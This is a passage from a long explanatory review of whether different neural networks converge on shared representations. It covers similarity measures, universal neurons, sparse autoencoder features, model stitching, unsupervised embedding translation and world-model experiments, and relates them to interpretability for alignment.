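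Any imperfect match would score lower under such a strict rule, so the fall itself is not very informative. It matters more that the rise with capability also flattened, for both neighbours and trees. The same thing happened with video and text. On this evidence, more capable models agree more about which inputs belong together, at both local and global scale, but converge much less on the distances between them.

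The evidence about distances is stronger than the evidence about global relations. Shi and colleagues prove that a minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. In the five-photograph example, the three shared links are exactly these nearest-neighbour links. The one link that differs joins the animals to everything else, and it is the only link that gives much information about the overall layout. In the real vision and language models that Shi and colleagues examined, about 88% of the shared links joined nearest neighbours. The remaining shared links were more common than expected by chance, but had no established trend with model size. Tree overlap therefore mostly measures the same thing as the nearest-neighbour score, which helps explain their rank correlation of 0.968 across the 204 pairs.

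### How close a match counts as convergence

These disputes stem from a disagreement about when two representations count as the same. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that nobody can say whether the platonic hypothesis is true until its supporters settle that question.

A very permissive standard makes agreement trivial. Suppose we treat two representations as the same whenever a reversible linear formula converts one into the other. If each network describes five photographs with five numbers each, such a formula almost always exists, even if one network's numbers are random. In principle, the Wikipedia test had this problem for any model with more values per input than there were inputs, which is one reason researchers use stricter measures. A very strict standard would require every distance to match exactly, and Yao and colleagues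 think that models with different widths and training goals will generally fail it.

The mathematical argument for the platonic hypothesis implies a strict form of agreement. Its idealised learners arrive at the same kernel apart from a constant, which cancels out when calculating distances, so all their distances should match. But as Shi and colleagues point out, the main evidence comes from shared neighbours, which is a far weaker kind of agreement.

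Shi and colleagues also suggest why distances might differ between learners that have picked up the same facts. In their simplified mathematical model, two learners with different contrastive training goals end up with the same order of distances but not the same distances, because each goal stretches them differently. RSA depends only on the order, so it should be high if this were the whole explanation for real networks. But Koepke and colleagues found the largest gap between vision and language models when they used RSA. Shi and colleagues also report that trained networks that didn't meet the model's assumptions contradicted several of its predictions.

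Vision models and language models place many of the same inputs in the same broad neighbourhoods, a finding that has survived every correction so far. All 204 pairs did so more than chance would explain, even after calibration, and among the models in the original study, the more capable language models agreed more with the vision models. Networks that learn from the same kind of data agree in much finer detail. This is roughly what Kulveit's view would predict, since those networks share more of their conditions, though optimists can reply that a caption leaves out much of what a picture contains.

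Researchers still dispute whether overall layouts converge, because the answer changes with how they calibrate CKA and which layers they compare. They also don't know whether vision and language models will keep growing more alike as both improve, or will continue to arrange fine detail differently. For alignment, the fine detail probably matters more than the distances between inputs. Someone translating between a doctor's concepts and an AI's could correct for stretched distances, but if the AI had never distinguished between two patients, the translator could not recover that distinction.

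## Whether networks share individual features and circuits

Translating between a doctor's concepts and an AI's requires knowing which parts of the AI to read. Similarity scores for whole networks don't identify those parts, so researchers have also compared networks part by part, starting with single neurons.

### Neurons that recur

Li and colleagues (2015) tried to match the neurons of separately trained networks. According to the summary in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024), the networks learned the same low-dimensional subspaces but not the same basis vectors. A subspace is the set of all mixtures of a few directions. Two surveyors can describe positions in the same flat field with different basis vectors, one measuring distance north and east, the other north-east and south-east. Both can locate every point, but they will generally record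 different numbers for it. If two networks differ like this, a search for matching neurons will find few, even though the networks hold the same information.

Dravid and colleagues (2023) found that some neurons, which they called "Rosetta neurons", encode the same concepts in independently trained vision models. Gurnee and colleagues looked for similar neurons in five copies of the language model GPT-2 that differed only in their random starting numbers. Because the copies shared an architecture and training data, the conditions were as favorable as possible for finding matches.

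They ran 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words) through the copies. For each neuron in one copy, they found the neuron in each other copy whose activity correlated most with its own. The best of many thousands of correlations will be fairly high by luck, so they also calculated the best correlation after randomly rotating the other copy's layers, which keeps the information but mixes the neurons. They counted a neuron as universal if its real correlations exceeded this baseline by more than 0.5 on average.

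In the medium-sized GPT-2, about 1.3% of neurons passed (1,253 of 98,304). The share was similar in Pythia-160M, another small language model, and 4.2% in the smaller GPT-2. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that no principle determines the threshold. Most of the neurons that passed had a clear interpretation. One responded to medical text, another to any word that followed a comma, and another made the model less likely to predict a year between 1700 and 2050. The neurons that passed were inactive most of the time and occasionally very active, as one would expect of a neuron that detects a single thing.

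The few universal neurons also seem to matter. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) tracked them through the training of five models and found that they appeared early and that over 80% stayed universal at later stages. Removing them made the models' predictions significantly worse.

Two separately trained copies of GPT-2 could share most of their features and still have few neurons in common, because many neurons respond to several unrelated things and features are often mixtures of neurons. The 1–4% share is therefore weaker evidence against the universality claim of Olah and colleagues than it appears.

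### Two ways to add on a clock face

Networks that share features may still compute with them differently. This is easiest to study in tiny networks with a task simple enough to solve by hand. One such task is modular addition, where numbers wrap around as on a clock face, so five hours after 8 o'clock is 1 o'clock. Zhong and colleagues (2023) showed that networks can learn more than one algorithm for it. The two best known are called the clock and the pizza.

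Both algorithms place the numbers around a circle. With 30° for each hour, 8 is at 240° and 5 is at 150°. The clock algorithm adds the angles to get 390°, which is the same direction as 30°, or 1 o'clock. To do so it has to multiply the two points' coordinates together, because

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β.

The pizza algorithm instead finds the point halfway between the two numbers, which requires only an average. Here that point lies at 195°, and doubling the angle also gives 390°. Its distance from the centre of the circle is |cos((α − β)/2)|, or 0.71 here. For two hours directly opposite each other, such as 2 and 8, the halfway point is the centre itself, which has no direction, so a network that uses the pizza algorithm needs another way to handle such pairs.

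A clock network and a pizza network could have identical circular features and give identical answers, so comparing their features would not reveal that they use different algorithms. The features can also vary. If each hour were placed 150° after the previous one instead of 30°, the hours would go round the circle in a different order, but each would still have its own position and both algorithms would still work.

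Chughtai and colleagues (2023) trained networks on group operations, a wider class of tasks that includes modular addition and combining the rotations of a square. Gurnee and colleagues report that this work found "mixed evidence" for universality. Networks trained on such tasks may differ more than other networks do, because the tasks have several exact solutions and the networks have nothing else to learn. Huh and colleagues would expect a network trained on many tasks to have fewer good solutions. Still, an auditor who had worked out how one hospital AI combines a patient's readings could not assume that another AI with the same features combines them the same way.

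### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

If features are mixtures of neurons, researchers need a way to find the right mixtures. Their main tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that they train on the activations of a larger one. It describes the activations at one layer, *h*, as a sum of a few directions from a long list, or dictionary:

*h* ≈ *b* + *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + … + *z*_F *d*_F.

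Each direction *d* stands for one feature, and its strength *z* is how active that feature is on the current input. The autoencoder's encoder calculates the strengths from *h*. Its decoder multiplies each direction by its strength and adds the results to *b*, a vector that is the same for every input. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to make this sum as close to *h* as possible.

The sum must use only a few features at a time. A common design, TopK, keeps the *k* largest strengths and sets the rest to zero. An older design, ReLU with an L1 penalty, adds a term to the training loss that grows with the total strength of the features. A typical dictionary might have 32,768 features for a layer of 2,048 neurons, with 128 features active at once. Researchers then look at the texts on which a feature is most active and try to describe what those texts have in common. They measure reconstruction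 quality by explained variance, the share of the variation in *h* that the sum reproduces.

### Features that depend on the random seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested whether this tool gives the same answer twice. They trained two TopK autoencoders on the same layer of Pythia-160M, with the same text in the same order, and changed only the random starting numbers. They then paired up the features so that the total similarity was as high as possible. A pair counted as shared if the encoder and the decoder both supported the match, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. (Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles.)

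Only 42% of the features were shared. The figure was 30% for a larger model, Llama 3 8B, with a dictionary of about 131,000 features. Even among nine autoencoders trained on the same layer of Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical one had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Many of the unmatched features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its closest counterpart in the other autoencoder responded to short fragments of words. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder gives a useful way to divide up a network's activations, not a list of the features the network truly uses.

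Both autoencoders were trained on the same network, so the network cannot have caused the difference between them. If researchers train one autoencoder on each of two networks and match only 30% of the features, the mismatch might come entirely from the autoencoders.

Part of the instability comes from the autoencoder's design. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap between autoencoders with L1 penalties, smaller dictionaries or longer training. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, compared the designs on one layer of GPT-2. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other training runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. With about 60 features active at a time, the L1 design had 81% stable features and 0.3% unstable ones, compared with 52% and 10% for TopK. But the L1 design explained 83% of the variance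 and TopK explained 89%, so some of the stability came with a loss of accuracy.

Gerasimov and colleagues also trained 96 TopK autoencoders to find out what the unstable features were. Most seemed minor. Because unstable features were rarely active, the researchers hid four times as many of them as stable ones, and this still damaged the model's predictions much less. Automatic descriptions of unstable features mentioned a substring, such as a particular run of letters, 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable features.

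The unstable features rarely reappeared individually, but together they covered much the same subspace in every run. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this effect with artificial data in 32 dimensions. They created 80 features pointing in unrelated directions and another 20 confined to a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run, but a feature from the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This shows that a crowded subspace is enough to cause instability, though not that it causes all the instability in real models.

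In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) give a theoretical reason to expect such failures. They prove that autoencoders trained on different amounts of data will learn the same features if four conditions hold. One is that all the best possible solutions contain the same features, which is false when many features share a plane. In experiments on the language model Gemma 2 2B, they compared autoencoders trained on less data with one trained on 500 million tokens. An autoencoder trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed activations almost as well, but only 2% of its features closely matched those of the larger run. With 50 million tokens, 29% did.

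Stable features are unlikely to be an artefact of the method, because almost all the stability disappeared when Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights. Features of the random network could still get plausible automatic descriptions, so a plausible description is poor evidence that a feature is real.

Researchers who match features across models find more agreement than chance would produce. In *Semantic Convergence*, Son, Rathore and colleagues (2025) paired the features of Gemma 2 2B with those of the larger Gemma 2 9B by how closely their activity correlated, then compared the geometry of the paired features. One measure of their alignment reached 0.73 in the middle layers, against less than 0.04 for random pairs, but representational similarity analysis on the same features reached only 0.22. The two models also belong to the same family, so they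 share much of their design.

### One dictionary for four language models

In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) train a single dictionary on four language models at once, so they don't need to match separate ones. The models are versions of Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 with one to two billion parameters, and they come from different developers. Because the models split text into tokens differently, the researchers cut each text into stretches that end at the same place for all four.

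Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but all four use the same numbered list of 32,768 features. For each stretch of text, the encoders score every feature. The system scales the scores so that no model dominates, adds them up across models, and requires all four models to use the 128 features with the highest totals. Half the time, it instead selects the 128 features using only one randomly chosen model's scores, to prepare for use with only one model running.

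In that setting, the shared dictionary explained on average 80.3% of the variance in a model's activations, compared with 83.1% for autoencoders trained separately on each model.

The figure of 96.6% is weaker evidence of shared features than it seems, because the models share only the numbering. Each decoder has its own direction for every number, and the whole system has as many parameters as four separate autoencoders. Feature 500 could in principle respond to medical text in Llama and to French in Gemma. Training discourages this in two ways. The joint choice of 128 features makes the models use the same numbers for the same text. The training objective also asks each decoder to reconstruct its own model's activations from the other models' feature strengths. Leaving out a small term that keeps features in use, the quantity to minimise is

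(average error within models) + λ · (average error across models),

with λ normally set to 1.

In an earlier, smaller experiment, Ognev and colleagues set λ to 0, which removes the second part. Explained variance hardly changed, falling from 94.5% to 94.3% of what separate autoencoders achieved. But explained variance across models fell from 0.60 to 0.04, and the typical correlation between two models' strengths for the same feature fell from 0.87 to 0.70. Of the 50 places in the text where each model used a feature most, the number shared between models fell from 20 to 10. A shared dictionary can therefore reconstruct each model well even when its features match much less closely across models. Some of the remaining match also came from the method, which still selected features jointly across the models.

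Ognev and colleagues acknowledge that training directly encourages two of their three signs of sharing, that the models activate the same features and that they do so with similar strength. It does not directly encourage the third, that a feature means the same thing in every model. To test this, they automatically generated descriptions of the features and checked how well each description predicted its feature's activity. Only about 17% of the descriptions were clear enough in at least one model to be worth testing on the others, but those carried over well. The features' effects on output were less similar across models, with scores for these effects having a correlation of only 0.48.

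In the same study, Ognev and colleagues also made a comparison with less sharing built in, training a separate autoencoder on each model and pairing the features afterwards. Out of 100,000 places, the two features in a typical pair had 15 of their 50 most active places in common. Chance would give practically none. The researchers chose the pairs for their high correlation, but the training had not pushed the models' features together. Two autoencoders can differ a lot even when trained on the same model, so 15 out of 50 may well understate what the models share.

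They also froze the dictionary and added Qwen3.5, a newer model with a substantially different architecture, training only its encoder and decoder. The result explained 97% as much variance as a separate autoencoder, and on new text its feature strengths had a typical correlation of 0.78 with those of the original models. Training again pushed the encoder to choose the same features, but the encoder is only a linear formula followed by a cut-off, so it could not have created the information. Qwen3.5's activations must already contain much of what the other models' features encode, in a form that is easy to extract. This is close to what optimists need for translation, though the model might use other units in its own computation.

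### Stitching networks together

Researchers can also compare networks without identifying their features. Model stitching, which Lenc and Vedaldi introduced in 2015, connects the early layers of one trained network to the later layers of another through a small converter, often a single linear layer. Researchers train only the converter. If the combined network performs nearly as well as the originals, the later layers can evidently use the early layers' converted output. Bansal and colleagues (2021) stitched different models together with minimal loss, which Gurnee and colleagues cite as a sign that the models learn similar representations.

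But a converter trained to get the right answers can succeed without learning to translate one network's representations into the other's. Given a photograph of a spaniel, it only has to produce a vector that the second network's later layers label "spaniel", even if that network might never produce such a vector itself. According to *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024), researchers have often stitched distant layers of classifiers with high accuracy, although early and late layers presumably do different work. According to *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025), such training can also overstate similarity, because the converter can exploit irregularities in how the networks make decisions.

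*Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) suggests replacing the early layers with those of an untrained network to measure how much the converter has learned by itself. If an untrained network can be stitched nearly as well as a trained one, the test shows little about what the trained network has learned.

Researchers can also train the converter to reproduce the second network's vectors for the same inputs. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* favours this direct matching as a compromise. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* argues that it can be too strict because it counts differences that the later layers ignore. It proposes that the stitched network should instead imitate the second network's internal steps from the join almost to the output. A pair of networks can therefore pass one version of the test and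 fail another, so what a successful stitch shows depends on the converter's training goal.

### Translating text without paired examples

Direct matching requires running the same inputs through both networks. A harder test is to translate between two networks without knowing which of their vectors correspond. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, attempted this with text embeddings, which are vectors that represent whole passages and are close together when the passages have similar meanings. They proposed a strong version of the platonic hypothesis, that networks with the same kind of data and training goal become so similar that a program can learn to translate between them without any matched pairs.

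Their program, vec2vec, receives one million vectors from each of two embedding models, with each set made from different passages than the other. It converts both sets into a common space and from there into either model's format. A second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish translated vectors from real ones, while vec2vec learns to produce translations that the discriminator classifies as real.

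Fooling the discriminator is not enough. A translator could produce a perfectly realistic set of vectors while turning every passage about dogs into one about tax law. Jha and colleagues therefore add three requirements:

- A vector that goes into the common space and back to its own format should come out unchanged.
- A vector translated into the other format and back should also return to where it started.
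- Passages that were similar before translation should be equally similar afterwards.

Vec2vec translated 8,192 vectors, and a translation counted as correct if the nearest real vector came from the same passage. When the two models were built on different base networks, between 82% and 100% of translations were correct, compared with essentially none of the untranslated vectors. When both models were built on BERT, 99–100% of the untranslated vectors were already correct, so vec2vec's high scores on those pairs are no evidence that it can translate.

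The scores were lower on unfamiliar text. Jha and colleagues trained vec2vec on questions and answers from Wikipedia and then tested it on patients' medical records. When the two models had different base networks, it found the right record 1% to 60% of the time. Training was also unreliable, so they tried several random starts for each pair of models and kept the best. For one pair, removing either of the last two requirements reduced the number of correct matches to almost zero.

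These difficulties came partly from vec2vec itself. *mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) got equal or better results on almost every pair of models with a linear map, a single grid of numbers that multiplies each vector. The method groups each model's vectors into 20 clusters and measures how similar the clusters are to one another within that model. If one model has a cluster close to two others and far from the rest, the method looks for a cluster in the same position in the other model. It repeats this 30 times with different clusters, uses the matches to estimate a rotation from one space to the other, and refines the estimate.

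| Translation | No translation | vec2vec | mini-vec2vec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite to GTR (different base networks) | 0% | 99% | 99% |
| GTR to E5 (different base networks) | 0% | 84% | 98% |
| E5 to GTR (different base networks) | 0% | 82% | 96% |
| GTE to E5 (same base network) | 100% | 99% | 100% |

Mini-vec2vec needed 60,000 sentences and less than ten minutes on a CPU, whereas vec2vec took one to seven days on a GPU. Mini-vec2vec's map is also close to a rotation, which can work only if the two spaces already have nearly the same shape. Its success is therefore stronger evidence of shared structure than vec2vec's, because a flexible network like vec2vec might have learned a complicated map between two quite different spaces.

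Christiano and colleagues worried that a translation from an AI's concepts to ours might become longer than a description of how people think. Between these embedding models, the whole translation is a 768-by-768 matrix. But the models all learned from human text to place similar passages close together, which makes them a favourable case for simple translation.

Matching by shape alone can work only if the shape is irregular enough. If four towns sit at the corners of a square, a list of the distances between them doesn't tell you which town is at which corner, because turning the square by 90° gives the same list. If no two distances were equal, there would be only one way to place the towns. *Identifiable alignment of unpaired representations* (2026) proves more generally that the correct map between two models of the same data-generating process can be identified exactly when the data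 have no such symmetries. The proof covers the best possible solution, which a practical method may not find.

### From text to images

Vision models are harder to match with language models because their overall layouts agree less. In *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone*, Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026) tried to match photographs with captions across 21 pairs of vision and language models, again without any matched examples. Their error score is the share of captions that are closer to a photograph than its true caption is, so 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Vec2vec was generally close to chance. Mini-vec2vec averaged 0.223, and their own method, GeoWarP, which also fits a rotation, averaged 0.154. CLIP, which was trained on 400 million image-caption pairs, scored 0.0006.

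GeoWarP's translations put 47% of images into the right one of ten broad object categories, where guessing would get 10%. The method also worked when the photographs and captions came from different datasets. Schnaus and colleagues could predict how well it would work from the similarity of the two spaces, measured by CKA. The coarse structure that vision and language models share is therefore enough to translate between them at the level of broad categories.

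Yin, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *From Pairwise to Collective*, improved the result by using several networks together. They combined seven vision encoders into one space and three text encoders into another, then looked for a single rotation between the two. When they fitted each pair of encoders separately, 68 of 105 attempts failed, meaning the translation error was above 0.05. With the combined spaces, none failed, and the average error fell from 0.146 to 0.010. At that error, about 100 of 10,000 captions would still rank ahead of the right one.

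The combined spaces were more alike than any pair of individual vision and text encoders (CKA of 0.73, versus 0.48–0.68). A likely explanation is that combining encoders partly cancels out their individual quirks while preserving the structure they share. If so, comparing networks two at a time underestimates how much the whole group has in common.

The translated encoders were still poor at fine distinctions, such as those between models of aircraft or types of traffic sign. This was true even when Yin and colleagues fitted the rotation using correctly matched images and captions, so better matching would not fix the problem.

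## Whether the world or human data causes the agreement

Networks might agree because they learn about the same world, because they learn from human data, or because many of them share a basic design, the transformer. Philosophers dispute how to interpret the agreement, but these explanations also predict different experimental results.

| What researchers change | If the world causes agreement | If human data cause it | If shared design causes it |
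|---|---|---|---|
| Different data, same design | It survives if both datasets cover the same part of the world | It falls as the datasets overlap less | It survives |
| Different design, same data | It survives | It survives | It falls |
| Physical measurements instead of photographs and text | It survives | It falls | It survives |
| No training | There is none | There is none | It is already there |

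More than one cause can operate at once, and the experiments so far suggest that all three contribute.

### When equal outputs force equal representations

For a large family of networks, some agreement follows from mathematics alone. The networks turn an input *x* into a vector *f*(*x*), give every possible output *y* a vector *g*(*y*), and calculate

*P*(*y* | *x*) = exp⟨*f*(*x*), *g*(*y*)⟩ / Σ exp⟨*f*(*x*), *g*(*y*′)⟩,

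where the sum runs over all possible outputs. Language models such as GPT-2 have this form, with the next token as the output, and so do many image classifiers. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved that if two such networks give identical probabilities for every input, a single linear formula converts one network's representations into the other's.

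Suppose two neural networks each represent a hospital patient as one number and assign probabilities to two outputs, "discharge" and "keep in". Each network has a fixed value for each output, and the log-odds are the patient's number multiplied by the difference between those two values. If that difference is 3 in the first network and 2 in the second, a patient with log-odds of 6 must have the number 2 in the first and 3 in the second. If the two networks' odds match for every patient, the second network's number is always 1.5 times the first's.

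If each input is represented by *M* numbers, the proof repeats this step for *M* pairs of outputs and solves the resulting equations. The differences between outputs must point in *M* independent directions, which requires at least *M* + 1 possible outputs. The smallest GPT-2 uses 768 numbers and has about 50,000 possible tokens, so this condition is easy to meet.

The theorem covers only the last layer before the output. When Roeder and colleagues compared four sizes of GPT-2, the last layers were indeed more similar across models than three earlier layers were. In small image networks, the similarity also increased with training data and width.

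This result supports the human-data explanation, because it holds whatever the world is like. Two perfect predictors of the same text would have to agree even if the text were entirely fiction. If they learned from different texts, their ideal probabilities would differ and the theorem would not guarantee agreement. The world could still cause agreement by giving different datasets similar statistics, but that needs separate evidence.

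### Why nearly equal outputs are not enough

Real networks never match exactly in their output probabilities, and a near match guarantees much less about their representations. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) showed this with pairs of artificial networks. For example, one classifier might arrange its labels around a circle and place each picture in the direction of its label. A second might use the same circle but shuffle the labels, moving the pictures with them. If the label vectors are long, both classifiers are almost certain of the right answer, so they give nearly the same probabilities. But "truck" may be next to "car" in one and next to "horse" in the other.

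In a simulation, Nielsen and colleagues lengthened the label vectors from 3 to 18. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between two networks, which is zero when they give identical probabilities, fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, but the linear similarity of their representations stayed at or below 0.001 on a scale that runs to 1. The tiny probabilities of the wrong answers contain the information about which labels are alike, but they hardly affect the divergence. Nielsen and colleagues also defined a stricter distance that gives these probabilities more weight, and proved that networks close by this distance have similar representations.

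They found a similar rearrangement in real networks when they trained the same classifier twice on ten categories of photographs. The two versions performed almost equally well, but one placed trucks between cars and ships, the other placed them between cars and horses, and their linear similarity was only 0.55. This example is less extreme than the simulation because the two versions' probabilities differed considerably. Each representation also had only two numbers, which leaves little room for a category to be close to several others. In tests on artificial data, wider networks agreed more.

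Training history can also leave a lasting difference in how networks represent their inputs. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) compared 20 pairs of networks that had different training histories but shared a final phase of 10,000 training updates. Average accuracy was 98.6% for one history and 98.5% for the other, and paired networks gave different answers on only 2.7% of examples, but their representations still differed measurably. Two hospital AIs could likewise be equally accurate but differ in which patients they represent as similar.

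### Agreement about attributes

What do networks share when their representations do agree? Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, propose that it is a record of which attributes each object has. In their model, a network represents an object *X* as

*f*(*X*) = *A*(*Z*(*X*) ⊙ *M*(*X*)) + noise.

*Z*(*X*) is a list of ones and zeros showing which attributes the object has. *M*(*X*) gives each attribute a weight, ⊙ means multiplying the two lists entry by entry, and *A* assigns each attribute a direction. Only *Z* is the same for every network. Two networks may give fur different weights and so give different distances from a spaniel to a wolf, but both will probably put the spaniel closer to the wolf than to a van. This would explain why networks agree more about neighbours than about distances.

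Bangachev and colleagues tested the idea by training sparse autoencoders on 30 sets of representations from text and image models. The autoencoders' features usually agreed more about which inputs were neighbours than the original representations did, especially between text and images. Subtracting each network's average representation also increased agreement for every pair.

Agreement was higher for common English words than for rare ones. The shortfall was roughly proportional to 1/√frequency, as sampling error is, so a word a quarter as common would have about twice the shortfall. The pattern remained in comparisons of only single-token words, or only words of one part of speech.

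Either the world or human data could produce this pattern. If rare words are noisy because networks have seen too few examples, more data should bring the networks closer together, as optimists expect. But people decide which words are common. The model also doesn't explain where the attributes come from. An AI might learn many attributes like having fur, which is a fact about the animal, and few like being a pet, which depends on how people treat it.

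Bangachev and colleagues also question Huh and colleagues' derivation, in which idealised learners converge on a representation of how often events occur together. A representation with a few thousand numbers may be too small to reproduce those frequencies for billions of items, and it is unclear how relevant the frequencies are to ordinary language models.

### Changing the data, the task or the design

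Training the same architecture on different data is one way to separate the causes. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) found that networks trained on different datasets had similar early layers but dissimilar later ones. Simple features such as edges may therefore depend little on the dataset, while more complex ones depend on it more.

Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, also varied the task while keeping the pictures the same. Each picture combined a shape, a digit and a colour. In one pair of networks, one learned to name the shape and the other the digit. In other pairs, the two tasks shared one attribute, and in the last pair both networks had to name all three. In separate experiments, they varied how many training examples two networks shared. Across nearly all the image and text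 models they tested, more overlap in either tasks or data was associated with more similar representations, and overlap in both had the strongest effect. Networks trained on the same pictures can therefore form different concepts, depending on what people train them to identify.

But networks can also agree when they have no task in common. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, trained transformers on questions about 5,075 real cities. The training data contained only code numbers for the cities and the answers to geometric questions, such as the distance between two cities or the area of the triangle formed by three, with no maps or coordinates.

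Networks trained on only one task arranged the cities very differently. Distance questions produced thread-like shapes, and compass directions produced scattered clusters. Networks trained on two or three tasks agreed much more, even when they had no tasks in common, with an average CKA of about 0.85 in the later layers. When Park trained one network on all seven tasks, plotting its representations with a standard method produced a recognisable world map.

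This is good evidence that the world can cause agreement, because the cities' locations were the only thing connecting the separate tasks. It also supports Huh and colleagues' argument that fewer representations work as the number of tasks grows. But Park used a single architecture and chose tasks that all depended on location. New knowledge also wasn't guaranteed to fit into the shared map. When Park taught the seven-task network about 100 imaginary cities through distance questions, the network couldn't use those cities in the other tasks.

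Fewer studies vary the architecture. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) compared three language models that read text from left to right with one that reads in both directions. The three had a higher CKA with one another than with the fourth, and architecture predicted CKA better than developer or data source did. The nearest-neighbour score did not divide the models this way. Four models are too few to settle whether architecture caused the difference, particularly since models with different architectures often have different training goals too.

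Usama and Chang go further. Because untrained language models had a higher CKA than trained ones, they conclude that training drives models apart and that the remaining agreement comes from shared architecture and data statistics. The averages alone don't establish this, because training could replace the networks' initial similarity with a different, smaller one that is learned.

### Learning to predict the results of actions

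A world model is a network that predicts how a scene will change after an action. Its training goal depends on what happens next, not on how people would describe the scene. In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained such models on five simulated tasks, including getting through a maze and handling a rope. Every model used a six-layer transformer as its predictor, but each predictor received its input from a different vision network that stayed fixed during training. The vision networks included several sizes of DINOv2, two other transformers (SigLIP and MAE), and ResNet, which has an older, convolutional design.

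The researchers compared each predictor's nearest neighbours with those of a reference predictor, which used the small DINOv2 and planned well on most tasks. Over ten passes through the training data, the SigLIP and MAE predictors became more like the reference on most tasks. Agreement was usually lower in the early predictors than in the vision networks, but often rose during training. The predictors did not generally become more like their own vision networks during this time, so learning to predict the results of actions probably created some agreement beyond what came from the vision networks. Training for up to 50 passes didn't steadily increase agreement further.

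The ResNet predictor stayed the least similar. Li, Ma and colleagues attribute this to architecture, but poor performance could also be responsible. In a task called Wall, the ResNet model succeeded 30% of the time, compared with 90% for the reference.

They also stitched the first three layers of one predictor to the last three of another, using small trained adapters. In the maze, the combined models succeeded in 72–90% of attempts. The results for Wall were more mixed:

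| First half of the predictor | Second half | Success in Wall |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | SigLIP | 62% |
| SigLIP | DINOv2 | 64% |
| DINOv2 | MAE | 42% |
| SigLIP | MAE | 50% |
| MAE | DINOv2 | 2% |
| MAE | SigLIP | 0% |

Li, Ma and colleagues mainly blame the failures on MAE's weaker planning. But the MAE model succeeded 56% of the time on its own, so its early layers contained useful information that the adapters failed to pass on. The combinations that worked are evidence of shared structure, though the adapters may explain part of their success.

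Even these models depend on many of the same human choices. People wrote the simulators, designed the common predictor and selected the images used to train the vision networks. The study shows that prediction can bring different visual inputs closer together, but it doesn't show what a learner with its own senses and design would do.

### Models of matter

Scientific models can learn from data much further from everyday human concepts. Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*, compared 59 models, most of them built for molecules, materials or proteins. Some take a molecule as input in the form of a string of letters and symbols, and others take the 3D positions of its atoms. The researchers compared most of these models using a version of CKA that counts only shared nearest neighbours, on up to 50,000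 structures from each dataset.

String models and atom-position models agreed more than the best pairs of vision and language models did. Many of the string models had learned from catalogues of molecules, while many of the atom-position models had learned to predict the energies of materials. The world explanation predicts such agreement despite different data and training tasks. However, the two kinds of input contained much the same information, because chemists designed the strings to record how atoms are connected, and those connections determine most of the shape of the small molecules in this test.

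Materials models that predicted energy more accurately also had representations closer to those of the best model, UMA Medium. Shared data could explain much of this trend, because the test materials came from OMat24, a dataset on which UMA and many of the other models had trained. Training on OMat24 would make a model both more accurate on the test and more like UMA. On these materials, models with the same training data but different architectures were consistently more alike than models with the same architecture but different data.

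Their training data also contained human approximations. The energies came from density functional theory, a method that approximates quantum mechanics. Nearly all the materials models learned from versions of the same approximation, so they could agree partly because they learned the same errors. One model, MACE-OFF, predicted the energies of small molecules well but represented them differently from the other strong models. Edamadaka and colleagues suggest that it found a solution that works only for a narrow range of molecules. But it also learned from a different dataset, calculated with a different approximation, which might explain why its representations differed.

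*The Platonic Universe* (2025) tested for agreement using astronomical measurements. It gave galaxy data to general-purpose networks without further training them on astronomy. Networks that captured more about the galaxies' physical properties also agreed more about which galaxies were most similar. This held even between images and spectra, which record how much light a galaxy gives off at each wavelength. The overall arrangement of galaxies in the networks' representations showed no such trend. People still chose the telescopes and trained the networks on other data, but they didn't put the similarities between galaxies into the measurements.

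Edamadaka and colleagues also tested the materials models on large molecules unlike anything in most of their training data. The models predicted energies poorly, yet almost all of them represented nearly the same information, and all missed much of what mattered about the molecules. On these molecules, the models grouped by architecture instead of training data. A high similarity score on unfamiliar inputs can therefore mean that networks miss the same information. Two hospital AIs might represent a patient with a new disease similarly only because neither captures what is unusual about her.

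## Whether networks represent things as people and brains do

Agreement among networks helps alignment only if the networks also represent things as people do. Researchers test whether they do by comparing networks' activations with brain recordings, and networks' similarity judgements with people's.

Huh and colleagues expect networks to converge with brains too, because both have to extract the structure underlying images, sounds and text. They also point out that developers train networks on tasks that evolution shaped our visual system to perform, such as recognising objects and separating them from their surroundings. That point also fits Kulveit's view, since developers chose those tasks and could choose others.

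### Predicting a brain's responses from a network

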